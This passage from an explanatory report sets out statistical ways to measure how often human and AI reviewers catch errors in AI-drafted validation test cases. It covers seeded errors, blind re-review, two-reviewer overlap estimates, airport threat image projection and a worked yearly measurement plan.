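For 12 of 20, it runs from 39% to 78%. More seeds narrow it slowly:

| Seeds planted | Seeds found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |

Comparing two rates takes more. Suppose the laboratory changes its approval form and hopes that detection rises from 60% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of confirming such a rise at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

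(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

seeds before the change and as many after it. A rise from 60% to 70% would take about 350 each time.

These formulas assume that every seed is an independent test. Twenty seeds that all omit the check of administrators' changes mostly test one piece of knowledge, so the real uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests. Zubeldia and colleagues allowed for a similar problem by resampling whole papers when they calculated their intervals, instead of treating each planted error as independent.

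The main bias is that planted errors are often easier to find than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 AI models review code that describes computer chips. Each of 42 designs had one version with a real bug, written by a language model, and another with a planted bug, such as a swapped operator. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504. They missed real bugs about three times as often, even though the detection rates of 94% and 98% look similar. Mahmud suggests that this is because a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that a language model wrote to look right. An AI-drafted test case is also written to look right.

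The gap can be far larger. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared AI code reviewers on artificial and real bugs using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bugs found with the share of flags that are right. The scores were 0.847 for artificial bugs and 0.066 for real ones. Both experiments tested AI reviewers, so the gap may be a different size for people, but errors made up quickly are probably easier for people to spot too.

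A faulty seed can bias the result the other way. In six of Mahmud's original 120 pairs, the "buggy" code worked correctly and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs the models had apparently missed. Similarly, if an expert plants an "omission" that another test already covers, a reviewer who correctly approves the test case will be scored as having missed an error.

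### Reviewing approved work again

Another method uses natural errors. The organisation gives a random sample of approved test cases to a second reviewer who does not know they were approved. Any errors the second reviewer finds are escaped errors.

Drug makers already do something similar with vials. *USP visual inspection expert answers question regarding AQL testing* describes a company that inspects every vial of a freeze-dried product and then reinspects a sample of 315 or 500. According to *Effects of the Annex 1 draft on 100% inspection of Parenterals*, a draft of the EU's rules for sterile products implies that a critical defect among vials that have passed would cast doubt on the whole earlier inspection.

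If the second reviewer finds nothing, the escaped-error rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of *e*, the chance that *n* sampled items are all error-free is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *e* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore below about 5% after 60 clean items and below about 1% after 300. Lijo applied this to an AI drafter that had made no errors in 140 briefs, which shows only that its error rate was below about 2.1%.

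In the running example, 4 of the 200 test cases are still faulty after the review. If the laboratory rechecks a sample of 50 cases, there is a 31% chance that it contains none of the four. If it contains one, scaling up gives an estimate of 4 escaped errors. The first review caught 6, so the estimated detection rate is 60%. This matches the true rate, but the interval around one error in 50 is so wide that the detection rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 86%.

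The second reviewer misses errors too, which makes the first review look better than it was. If the second reviewer finds only 60% of the errors that escaped the first, finding none in 60 items puts the rate of escaped errors below about 3/(0.6 × 60), or 8%, instead of 5%. The company can measure the second reviewer's catch rate by planting a few known errors in the sample. These misses matter less when the company compares two ways of reviewing. As Lijo points out, a recheck that misses the same share of errors in both groups makes the difference between them look smaller but can't create one. The comparison can still mislead if the recheck is better at finding one kind of error and the two ways of reviewing miss different kinds.

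Some rechecks should also include a hands-on test of the system, as with the sampled test cases discussed earlier, because rereading can't reveal an error that neither the original reviewer nor the rechecker would recognise.

### What two reviewers have in common

When two people review the same package separately, the overlap between the errors they find can help estimate how many they both missed. Biologists use the same idea to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

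Suppose one reviewer finds 6 errors, the other finds 5, and 3 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 3 of the first one's 6, or half. If that person also found half of all the errors in the package, the 5 they found are half of the total:

6 × 5 / 3 = 10.

Together the reviewers found 6 + 5 − 3 = 8, so 2 errors remain and the pair's detection rate is 80%.

Small numbers make this unstable. With an overlap of 2 the estimate is 15 errors, and with an overlap of 4 it is 7.5. If the reviewers share none, the formula divides by zero. A correction by the statistician Chapman avoids that:

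(6 + 1) × (5 + 1) / (3 + 1) − 1 = 9.5.

An approximate 95% range is 8, the number already found, to about 13. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* notes that such estimates can be extremely high or low, which makes it hard to know whether to trust a given one.

The formula also assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. In the earlier package, each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding each of the 4 hard errors and about a 77% chance of finding each of the 6 easy ones. On average, each reviewer finds 5 errors, and the two have about 3.6 in common, nearly all of them easy. Using these averages, the estimate is 25/3.6, or about 7 errors. The pair finds 6.4 errors, so its detection rate appears to be 92%, when it is actually 64% because there are 10 errors. Errors that neither reviewer could recognise, perhaps including the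 audit-trail error, don't affect the estimate.

If the second reviewer sees the first one's comments, the overlap grows and the estimate falls further. If the reviewers divide the work, with one looking mainly at audit trails and the other at calculations, they find few of the same errors and the estimate is too high.

Studies of software inspection suggest that an estimate from two reviewers can be good enough to pick out the worst documents but not accurate enough to report as a detection rate. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections under 48 combinations of inspectors' ability, errors' difficulty and the share of difficult errors. Chapman's formula led to better decisions about which documents to inspect again than the usual practice of passing everything after one inspection. Briand and colleagues used real inspections of requirements documents and found that estimates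 tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a different formula, which allows for some errors being harder to find than others. For validation, the two-reviewer estimate is best treated as a minimum number of errors.

### Errors that surface in use

The last method is to log missed errors as they surface. These are natural errors with real consequences.

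*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes such a log for AI companies. For each AI-generated output, the company would record whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects it had, and whether each defect was found during review, after review or in production. The paper rates the feasibility as low to moderate, depending on the type of output. One difficulty is that people and AI often write parts of the same output.

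Escaped errors take time to surface, so the newest packages appear to have the highest detection rates. Suppose each of the laboratory's 4 escaped errors has a 10% chance of surfacing in any year. On the day of approval, the records show 6 errors caught and none missed, an apparent detection rate of 100% when the true rate is 60%. The expected apparent rate is about 94% after one year and still 79% after five, by which time the tool and the reviewers may both have changed. Many errors never surface. For example, an audit-trail test that checks too little causes no visible trouble until somebody alters a result and the log fails to show it.

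Errors discovered late are still useful examples of what reviewers miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on bugs that people had found before or after the code was merged into the main program. The top five findings from Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, covered 79.6% of the bugs found before merging but only 64.2% of those found afterwards. Bugs that got past one review were also harder for another reviewer to catch. A company that bases its planted errors only on ones its reviewers have caught will therefore tend to plant easy ones.

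### Threat images at airports

Airport security has the most developed system of seeded errors. *Threat image projection* inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the same bag again without the inserted image. If not, staff inspect the bag further. Screeners also learn when they have missed a projected threat.

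Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They examined how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones reliably. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 projections per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 projections on average within a half-year.

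The test became less informative as scores rose. In the first half-year, 93 projections were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but by the eighth half-year it took 189, because most screeners were close to the maximum score. They may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images in the library. The airport replaced at least 10% of these images a year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

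Scores on projected threats predict performance with real objects. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Screeners detected the item in 79% of 1,184 such tests, and an increase of one standard deviation in projection score was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of detection. An earlier study had found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another, so this larger analysis is important support for the method. But the hit rate was higher for projected threats than in the covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who scores 90% would find 90% of real threats.

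Some projected threats are easier to detect because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 of the airport system's images. About one in six contained an obvious artefact, such as a bomb passing through the solid heel of a shoe or lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Only the odd angles made threats easier to detect. The researchers estimate that without them, screeners would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%. Artefacts appeared in about 7% of images where the system projected the threat into a packed bag, compared with about 45% where it projected the threat among loose items in a tray.

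Airports also use projections to improve detection, because they make targets less rare and give screeners feedback. The evidence that projections improve detection is weaker than the evidence that the scores are meaningful. Neither study compared screeners who worked with projections to screeners who worked without them, and the rise in scores over four years may partly reflect familiarity with the images. A screener who hears that a bag contained no projection may also wrongly conclude that it contains no threat, which is one reason Buser and colleagues don't regard projections as a replacement for covert tests.

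### Keeping seeds out of the records

A planted error in an approved validation document would be a false record, and a forgotten one could cause the harm that the review is meant to prevent. The airport procedure suggests a way to avoid this. The company plants errors only in copies of drafts, never in approved documents. After the reviewer approves or rejects an altered copy, the software withdraws it and queues the original draft, which is the only version the reviewer signs. Someone outside the review team keeps a list of all planted errors, and the software blocks the package from release until it has withdrawn every altered copy. The quality unit approves this procedure beforehand, so that an inspector who finds an altered copy can see why it exists.

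The original draft should go back to the same reviewer later, mixed with other drafts, or go to a different reviewer. Otherwise the reviewer might approve it without checking carefully because the known error is gone, much as a screener might relax once the projection disappears.

### Making seeds realistic

Litvak's first attempt at planting errors in psychology papers failed because AI reviewers found nearly all of them. The errors became harder to find when he also deleted text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. For validation, the best sources of errors to plant are those that were discovered late and those the drafting tool made in its trial run on completed packages. An expert can then build the same kind of omission into other test cases, as in the training exercise.

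Seeded errors should not leave accidental clues. One kind of seeded error in Lijo's experiment replaced a company's figure with another company's, so the same number appeared twice in the brief. The AI reviewer caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds. In a validation package, the clue might be a recent manual edit in the version history or a missing step number.

An organisation can check whether seeded errors resemble natural ones by mixing the two and asking experts to tell them apart. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) did this with bugs that a language model had planted in programs, and found no evidence that the experts could do so reliably. Passing this check doesn't prove that a seeded error is as hard to find as a natural one, because the experts already know that every item contains an error.

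### False alarms and types of error

Detection rate alone can mislead, because a reviewer who rejects everything finds every seeded error. In Mahmud's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty designs, which would have made it look like one of the best reviewers, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. Reviewers can also flag a faulty design for the wrong reason. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the actual defect in only 41%. The training exercise's rule that a catch counts only if the reviewer names the real fault should therefore apply to seeded errors too.

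To count false alarms, somebody has to judge whether the reviewers' objections are correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured missed errors and false alarms separately for an AI checker of scientific papers. The researchers planted 90 errors in 15 papers to measure how many the checker found, and people verified all 316 problems it had reported in 60 published papers to measure how often it was right. A laboratory can verify its reviewers' rejections in the same way, since someone has to look at them anyway.

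An overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness in catching one type of error. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the AI systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested on astrophysics papers, found 40.7% of all planted errors. It found about half of the errors in numbers or mathematics, but only 8.9% of those in citations. Rates for individual error types are less precise, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points for mathematics compared with 6 for the overall rate.

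The overall rate also depends on the mix of seeded errors. If reviewers find 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives an overall rate of 60%. If four fifths of the errors in real drafts are hard, the actual rate is 42%. The company should weight the results by the types of error it finds in blind re-reviews, or at least report each type separately.

### Targets and punishment

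Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and the EU requires extra training for those who score below a set threshold. Airports have hundreds of projected test images per person, whereas a validation department will have perhaps two dozen planted errors. A ranking based on so few would mostly reflect luck. Punishing reviewers for missed ones would also teach them to look for signs that an error was planted and to warn each other. The company can show reviewers their own misses privately and report results for the whole team.

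Drug makers qualify the individual inspectors who check vials for particles and cracks, and this is a better model than a league table. ISPE recommends a library of defects, test sets and limits for each category of defect, all under change control. Inspectors requalify every year with samples from the library, and *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)* advises taking account of difficult conditions such as fatigue. In an interview with PharmTech, the inspection specialist Shabushnig recommends a test set that differs from the training set and doesn't contain too many defects, so that the test resembles routine work. The industry's *Visual Inspection Guide* (2025) also includes a false reject rate in the qualification. A quality unit that accepts these methods for vials should already be familiar with the idea of seeded test cases.

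### A plan for the laboratory

Suppose the laboratory reviews one package of 200 AI-drafted test cases a month, with four reviewers and about six minutes per test case. A measurement plan for one year could look like this:

| Activity | Per package | Per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant errors among the drafts | 8 | 96 | Detection rate by type of error |
| Check every rejection | About 11, plus rejected seeds | About 130, plus rejected seeds | False alarms |
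| Review approved test cases again, blind | 15 | 180 | Escaped errors |
| Plant errors in the blind sample | 2 | 24 | Errors that the second reviewer misses |
| Compare two reviewers on the riskiest functions | 40 | 480 | Minimum number of errors |
| Log errors that surface later | All | All | Kinds of error that escape |

Before the first package, two experts write the seeded errors and agree that each one makes its test case inadequate. About two thirds are omissions, such as an audit-trail test without an attempt to edit the log. The rest are wrong expected results or steps that don't match the specification. The reviewers know that every package contains seeded errors, but not how many. Because the seeding never stops, any extra care it causes is part of ordinary review and doesn't distort the measurement.

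The blind re-reviewer has the risk assessment and spends about 18 minutes on each of 17 test cases. For one of these cases, the re-reviewer also tries out the function in a test copy of the system. Including the extra seeds that the first reviewers read, the plan adds about six hours of reading to a 20-hour review, plus the time to write seeds and check rejections.

After a year, the reviewers might have found 58 of the 96 seeded errors, or 60%, with an interval from 50% to 70%. Separate rates for each type of error are more useful. If the reviewers found 30 of the 64 omissions and 28 of the 32 other errors, they caught 47% of the omissions (35% to 59%) and 88% of the others (72% to 95%). The checks on rejections show 72 real errors caught and 60 false alarms, with the false alarms affecting about 2.6% of the sound drafts.

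Now suppose that the blind re-review found 3 errors in 180 approved test cases, and that the second reviewer caught 18 of the 24 seeds in that sample, or 75%. The escaped-error rate is then about (3/180)/0.75, or 2.2%, which is about 53 errors in the year's 2,400 test cases. The first review therefore caught 72 of an estimated 125 errors, or about 57%. This is consistent with the seed result, but the estimate is based on only 3 errors, so the true rate could be from about 32% to 87%. If the first review had caught 90% of its seeds, the laboratory should have suspected that the seeds were too easy.

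The laboratory decides in advance what it will do with the results. With 47% of omissions caught, it might add the list of required audit-trail properties to the approval form and change nothing else for the second year. Seeding another 64 omissions would give it an 80% chance of confirming a rise in the catch rate to about 71%. To confirm a smaller improvement, it would need more seeded errors, or results from other departments that use the same form.
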